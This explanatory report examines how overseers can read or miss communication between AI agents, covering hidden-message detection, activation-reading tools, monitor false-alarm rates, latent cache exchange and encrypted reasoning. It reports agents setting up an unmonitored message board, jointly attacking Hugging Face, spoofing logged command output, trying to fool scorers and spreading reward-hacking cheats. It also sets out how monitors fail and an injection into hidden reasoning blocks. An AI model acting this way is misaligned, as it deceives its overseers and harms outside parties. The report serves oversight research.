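All of this requires an overseer who can intercept the text, show it to both models and score their decisions somewhere safe. The overseer must also choose the right task, and Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks based on specific dangers. With the right task, even one hidden bit can produce a large gap between the models' scores if the decision depends on it. Poor instructions to the sentinel will make innocent text look coded, and a receiver that detects signs of a test could do badly on purpose.

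The effect also has to appear during the test. Numbers from an owl-loving teacher fail this condition, because the preference appears only after training.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Comparing how different readers understand a text cannot reveal reasoning that was never written down, and models seem to be writing down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers are therefore trying to monitor activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute for each token.

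*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, into sentences. The method trains two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Leaving out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training favours more informative descriptions.

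Anthropic's researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, even though it had not written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. That would be useful when a reader can find nothing in the data, as in subliminal learning.

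The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. Like Alice and Bob, two copies of a model rewarded for passing numbers through text could settle on phrasing from which the second copy recovers the numbers while a person takes the words at face value. The description would then itself be two-audience text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions read plausibly and became more informative during training, but still used independent methods to check what the descriptions suggested about particular cases.

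Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when one of the inputs changes slightly. If raising an input by 0.01 raises an output by 0.03, the entry is 3. The lens averages these tables over many tokens to get one fixed conversion for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some tokens contribute mostly noise to the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into groups, calculates a table for each group and learns to ignore the groups that give poor results. In preliminary tests, it more reliably found the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning.

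Single neurons, the small units in a network, can also serve as detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that well-chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For fine-tuned models with backdoors or subliminally learned traits, they also compared each neuron with its counterpart in the base model. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

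Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A mistaken translation can read as smoothly as a correct one, so a person needs other evidence to tell them apart. If a company keeps its model's weights private, its customers can't use these tools themselves and have to rely on the company to do so.

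### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Taylor and colleagues report that developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor at Anthropic, which adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to assess the conversation for misuse. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

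Misuse is a different target from hidden messages, but the figures are a reasonable guess at what a good monitor might achieve. Imagine that a company's agents exchange a million messages and that one in 1,000 hides something. A monitor that catches 78 per cent of the 1,000 hidden messages finds 780. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 innocent messages, which is 9,990. The share of alarms that are real is

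780 ÷ (780 + 9,990) ≈ 7 per cent

If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 900 hours, and 93 per cent of that time would go on innocent messages. The proportion falls quickly as hidden messages become rarer:

| Share of texts that hide something | Real alarms per million texts | False alarms per million texts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
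| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% |

The last row uses the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems on the public web. Even searching for known phrases there produced more false matches than real ones.

A second monitor helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same accuracy and checked the 10,770 alarms from the worked example, it would keep about 608 of the real ones and 100 of the false ones, so 86 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. But two language models may well make the same mistakes. For example, both can wrongly flag an article that quotes a prompt injection. If their mistakes overlap in this way, the second monitor would remove far fewer false alarms.

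The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. Deleting 10,000 misplaced invisible characters harms almost nobody, but 10,000 false accusations of secret messaging would soon lead reviewers to ignore the monitor. A method that works on one kind of text often does nothing for another, so the table below lists the most useful method for each kind.

| Kind of text | Best method | Access needed | Main failure |
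|---|---|---|---|
| Text that isn't displayed | Compare displayed with extracted text | The copy of the page or file that the model received | Flags menus, speaker notes and accessibility labels |
| Invisible characters | Check every code point against a list | The stored text | Removing them all damages flags, joined emoji and Persian |
| Strings that look like noise | Perplexity | The text and a model that gives token probabilities | Misses fluent text |
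| Messages inside innocent text | Compare a reader who can decode with one who can't | The message, a copy of the receiver and a task with known answers | Misses information that the task doesn't test |
| Reasoning that overseers can't follow | The same comparison for coded reasoning, and internal-state readers for reasoning left out of the text | The reasoning and the model, including its activations | The model may do badly on purpose, or the translation may be wrong |
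| Training data that carries a trait | Compare the trained model with its base model | The weights of both models | Finds the trait only after training |

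## Human oversight of messages between models

People oversee groups of agents largely by reading what the agents write, or by having another model read it. But text can carry content that a reader misses. If agents come to use this, a person could read every message and still not know what the agents had told each other. Methods for detecting such content help only if somebody applies them to the messages agents send each other.

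The argument assumes that somebody is reading the messages, that agents can settle on a code without anyone noticing, and that they have a reason to use one. Each assumption can be challenged, and an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is useful evidence on all three.

### Whether anyone reads the messages

OpenAI runs many of its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where most agents are supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some agents began to leave notes in Artifactory, a service from which they could install software. On 12 May, an agent used it to ask others for a missing file. Agents that found such notes replied, and the service became a message board. In July, agents used a later version of the board to plan and carry out a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

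METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents on the main board sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The messages METR quotes are in abbreviated but recognisable English.

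OpenAI had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these evaluations. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board, but the people who handled the later incident did not know how significant this was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the board and decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, engineers rebuilt Artifactory after an outage, which happened to erase the board, but the agents had built another by 8 July.

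In this case the content was in the open and nobody was paying attention, whereas the argument concerns what an attentive reader would miss. Volume is part of the problem, since a person reading one message a minute would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read less than a week of messages. METR's investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 of computing credits. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators had used a model involved in the incident, so the method would fail if models really were conspiring. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part in the attack than an unreleased research model did.

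The incident is also evidence that reading what models write is useful. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. But the agents wrote about their plans so openly that a weaker monitor might have detected them too.

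### Whether agents could agree on a code, and why they might

When Rippin and colleagues asked copies of a model to plan a covert channel without consulting each other, the plans almost never matched in every detail. The message board shows how agents might get past this obstacle, by first making contact and then agreeing on whatever conventions they like. OpenAI found that contact often began when an agent left a reminder for itself in a shared service, and another agent found it, inferred that others were present and wrote back. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training in which agents collaborate through an approved tool.

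Other companies' models may do the same. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a UK AISI report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs.

Agents that agree on a code in plain text leave a record of the agreement. The agents on OpenAI's board developed their own vocabulary. "HOLD" asked others to wait, and an agent was "poisoned" if it had seen an answer it was not supposed to have. METR could usually work out such terms from the messages, though it first mistook "PHASEONE", part of an agent's name, for a stage of a project. An overseer with the complete record has a good chance of learning a code that agents discussed openly. The record would not help with a code like the one in Dineen and colleagues' network game, which emerged from feedback without either agent describing it.

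The agents at OpenAI had something to hide from an automated scorer, which they believed would check their transcripts to see whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents always said they wanted to fool the scorer, and they did not seem interested in disguising their chains of thought. Cotra, one of the investigators, says in her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky but could easily have done so if they had been concerned about human investigators.

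Training could give agents that concern. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that limits on tokens and turns reward agents for short messages, which may be harder for people to interpret. Agents that compete for credit might obscure their work so others can't copy it. Adding a model to penalise bad behaviour may not help if the behaviour still earns a high reward, because agents then gain by hiding it from that model. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect on a model's written reasoning.

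Nobody has shown that such pressure has led agents at a leading developer to create a shared code. In one of the training runs behind the research model, unauthorised communication stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply. This suggests that training rewarded agents for communicating, whether or not they had a reason to conceal it.

### Cheating that spreads in plain sight

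Harmful behaviour can also spread between agents through text that anyone can read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to write short programs. Each program had to pass several tests, one of which was wrong, as if a test of an adding program required 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail that test, but an agent could cheat by adding a line that returned the expected wrong answer for that one case. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

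In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of programs their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled each program as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Vaid then varied the record's contents, including the information about the cheat.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
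| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest programs | 4% |
| At least one accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The last row matters most for oversight. The reviewer read the programs and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, about as many as any monitor could. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected cheats would have prevented this.

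Vaid argues that the label acts as permission. When agents wrote out their reasoning, they often mentioned that the record marked the cheat as accepted. But the record also shows how to pass a test that no correct program can pass, which helps explain why agents copied cheats marked as rejected. In a separate test, a working cheat with no named author raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

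Vaid also says that cheating arose spontaneously, because a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. That cheating depended largely on one sentence in their instructions, which said that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

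In another experiment, Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the programs of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. But cheating spread with only one of the two programming problems; with the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

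Agents that had seen an accepted cheat could carry the habit over to a new problem. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, so most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation rather than on the notes.

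All of these tasks were short programming problems with one faulty test, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But agents have spread cheating in a less artificial setting. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a way to make an unproven statement count as proved. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

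The agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced each other in much the same way. One paused because it recognised that the next step was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused, but METR found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. Anderson cautions that these agents may have been unusually easy to persuade, since an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

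### Agents that exchange internal states

Overseers can at least read a shared record of programs, but they would have less to read if agents stopped using ordinary text. That change need not be exotic, since many agents already send each other structured records, which people can read with some practice. On OpenAI's board, agents also split files into so many pieces that the stored copy had about 1.2 million entries, according to Cotra, and they wrote programs to put the pieces back together. A person reading one entry would have learned almost nothing.

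A more radical approach is for agents to exchange key-value caches instead of text. Each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which attention uses when processing later tokens. The cache stores these lists so that the model does not have to compute them again. Normally, one agent writes its results as text and the next agent processes that text from the beginning. If the first agent passes on its cache instead, the second can continue from it directly.

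*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system built on this principle. At each step of an agent's reasoning, the software takes the list of numbers from the model's last layer, adjusts it and feeds it back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token. After up to 80 such steps, it passes the agent's cache to the next agent. In a typical team, a planner, a critic and a refiner work this way, and only the last agent, the solver, writes text.

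LatentMAS was up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than the systems it was compared with and 4 to 4.3 times as fast as teams that exchanged text. It also produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens. The gains in accuracy were often small, and on one set of easy science questions, teams built on the model Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower with caches (98.8 per cent) than with text (99.1 per cent), though with caches they used 490 tokens instead of 2,085.

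The researchers calculate that a single step in Qwen3-8B could hold as much information as about 377 tokens of text. At that rate, a complete transcript of 80 steps would run to

80 × 377 ≈ 30,000 tokens

for one agent's work on one question. This is a theoretical capacity, and a real step may hold far less, but it suggests how much an overseer could lose.

LatentMAS needs agents that run copies of the same model. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache for use by another, even one from a different company. Their method was about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate than exchanging text and 2.5 times as fast on average. In one test, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the first model spent 1,312 writing its message. Passing the cache took 445 milliseconds in total, and most of the time saved came from not writing a message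 that a person could have read.

This is a growing field. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, covers 18 main methods, and *Think Before You Speak* (2026) combines the caches of models of different sizes without training. Few researchers have considered what happens if an agent is dishonest. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) examines this case and notes that earlier work mostly concerned cooperation and efficiency. *KVMARK* (2026) puts a watermark in caches to check that nobody has altered them in transit. The watermark would expose tampering by an outsider but not reveal what the sender had put in.

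It isn't clear that the caches improve accuracy by passing on thoughts. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this in LatentMAS by giving the receiving agent a cache from a different question. In tests with Qwen3-8B where only the sender had the necessary facts, the receiver answered every question correctly with the right cache, and about a quarter correctly with a cache that contained no relevant facts. With the cache from a different question, it usually gave that question's answer. So the cache does convey information, and the receiver relies on it even when it is misleading.

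On standard test questions, which the receiver could have solved alone, scores with the right cache and the wrong one were within 2.8 points of each other. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using the wrong cache lowered it by 0.4. The receiver seems to benefit from having some normal cache, whatever question it came from. Results on such tests are therefore a poor reason to give up readable messages, although the time savings are real.

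### Reasoning that only the provider can read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt their models' chains of thought, so customers cannot read them, according to Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. The customer's software receives an encrypted block, stores it and sends it back with the next request. The provider decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. One purpose of the encryption is to stop competitors from training models on that reasoning. The customer may see a summary, but the full reasoning was about five times as long.

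The researchers recovered the hidden reasoning through a flaw that the providers have since largely fixed. They decoded 315,320 blocks from agent sessions that people had published online and found 182 credentials, including 62 access keys and 33 passwords. The people who published these sessions couldn't read the blocks, so they couldn't have removed the credentials. The researchers also showed that an attacker could plant an instruction in a block and that a model would then treat the instruction as its own earlier reasoning. Neither the user nor a monitor that read only the visible conversation would see it.

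Under this arrangement, only the provider can compare what a model wrote to itself with what it told the customer, so the provider becomes the overseer. A company that uses such a model to manage its payments is responsible for those payments but has to trust the provider's monitoring. When models exchange caches instead of text, even the provider has nothing to read. Someone with the model's weights could try to translate the caches into words, but the tools for this are not yet reliable.

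Outsiders have even less access. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but could not read the board where they planned it. OpenAI invited METR's investigators to read the agents' raw reasoning for a total of six days but limited them to publishing thirty excerpts. In both cases, the people with the most reason to check the messages depended for access on OpenAI, whose agents had sent them.

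### What each safeguard buys

Checking agents' actions as well as their words works regardless of how they communicate. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate, on 19 July, came from unusual use of login credentials, not from anything an agent wrote. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. A check before each risky action would be faster, and OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews such actions and can block them or ask the user. In early tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions OpenAI examined.

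Human oversight causes delay, and reviewing one agent at a time can miss a plan that several agents share. Anderson gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that split a spying operation into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. An overseer would need to review all the agents' actions together. Developers must also be careful using such checks in training. Vaid cites research in which penalising only a model's final actions still taught it to hide its cheating in its reasoning, and the hiding carried over to new tasks.

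Complete logs let investigators reconstruct what happened, if agents can't alter them. The agents at OpenAI found a way to appear to run one command while running another. In one of METR's transcripts, an agent runs a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such substitutions, all apparently small tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors use. That conflicts with METR's account, unless those systems use a different record from the one OpenAI gave METR. A log kept outside the agents' computers would be safer. Logs also collect secrets, as the published sessions did, so a company that keeps everything has more to protect.

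Rewording messages in transit disrupts codes that depend on phrasing, though the agents in Dineen and colleagues' game partly learned to work around it. Rewording does not stop harmful messages written in plain words, because it preserves their meaning. Any faithful paraphrase of "GO" still means "proceed", and if a program cheats, a rewritten version that behaves the same way will cheat too. The company can also reword messages only on channels it knows about, which do not include the board.

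Mixing model families should make it less likely that a group of agents will all fail in the same way, or that a monitor will share their weaknesses. For this reason, Anderson recommends using monitors from a different family. Vaid's results seem to support this, since the Claude model refused to copy cheats that the OpenAI models copied. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and others in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company would therefore have to test its own combination of models. It might also have to send confidential messages to a competitor's model, and that model could not read encrypted reasoning from another provider.

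Requiring agents to communicate in natural language keeps all the other kinds of reading possible. The main drawback is speed, since exchanging caches was 2.5 to 4.3 times as fast. The rule also can't make a model write down what it can work out internally. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that GPT-5.5, without any written reasoning, succeeds half the time at tasks that take people about three minutes, and projects that frontier models will reach about seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra's reported limit on competition mathematics is already well beyond that, although the two estimates use different methods. The rule is more useful between agents than within one, because an agent can solve a problem without writing anything but must send a message to share the answer with another agent.

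Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also drawing up rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such rules might have led to a different decision on 27 June.

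None of these measures obliges OpenAI to keep its agents' messages readable to people. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, those agents relied on reasoning in natural language for their most complex tasks. This describes the agents in early 2026 and does not commit the companies to keeping them that way.
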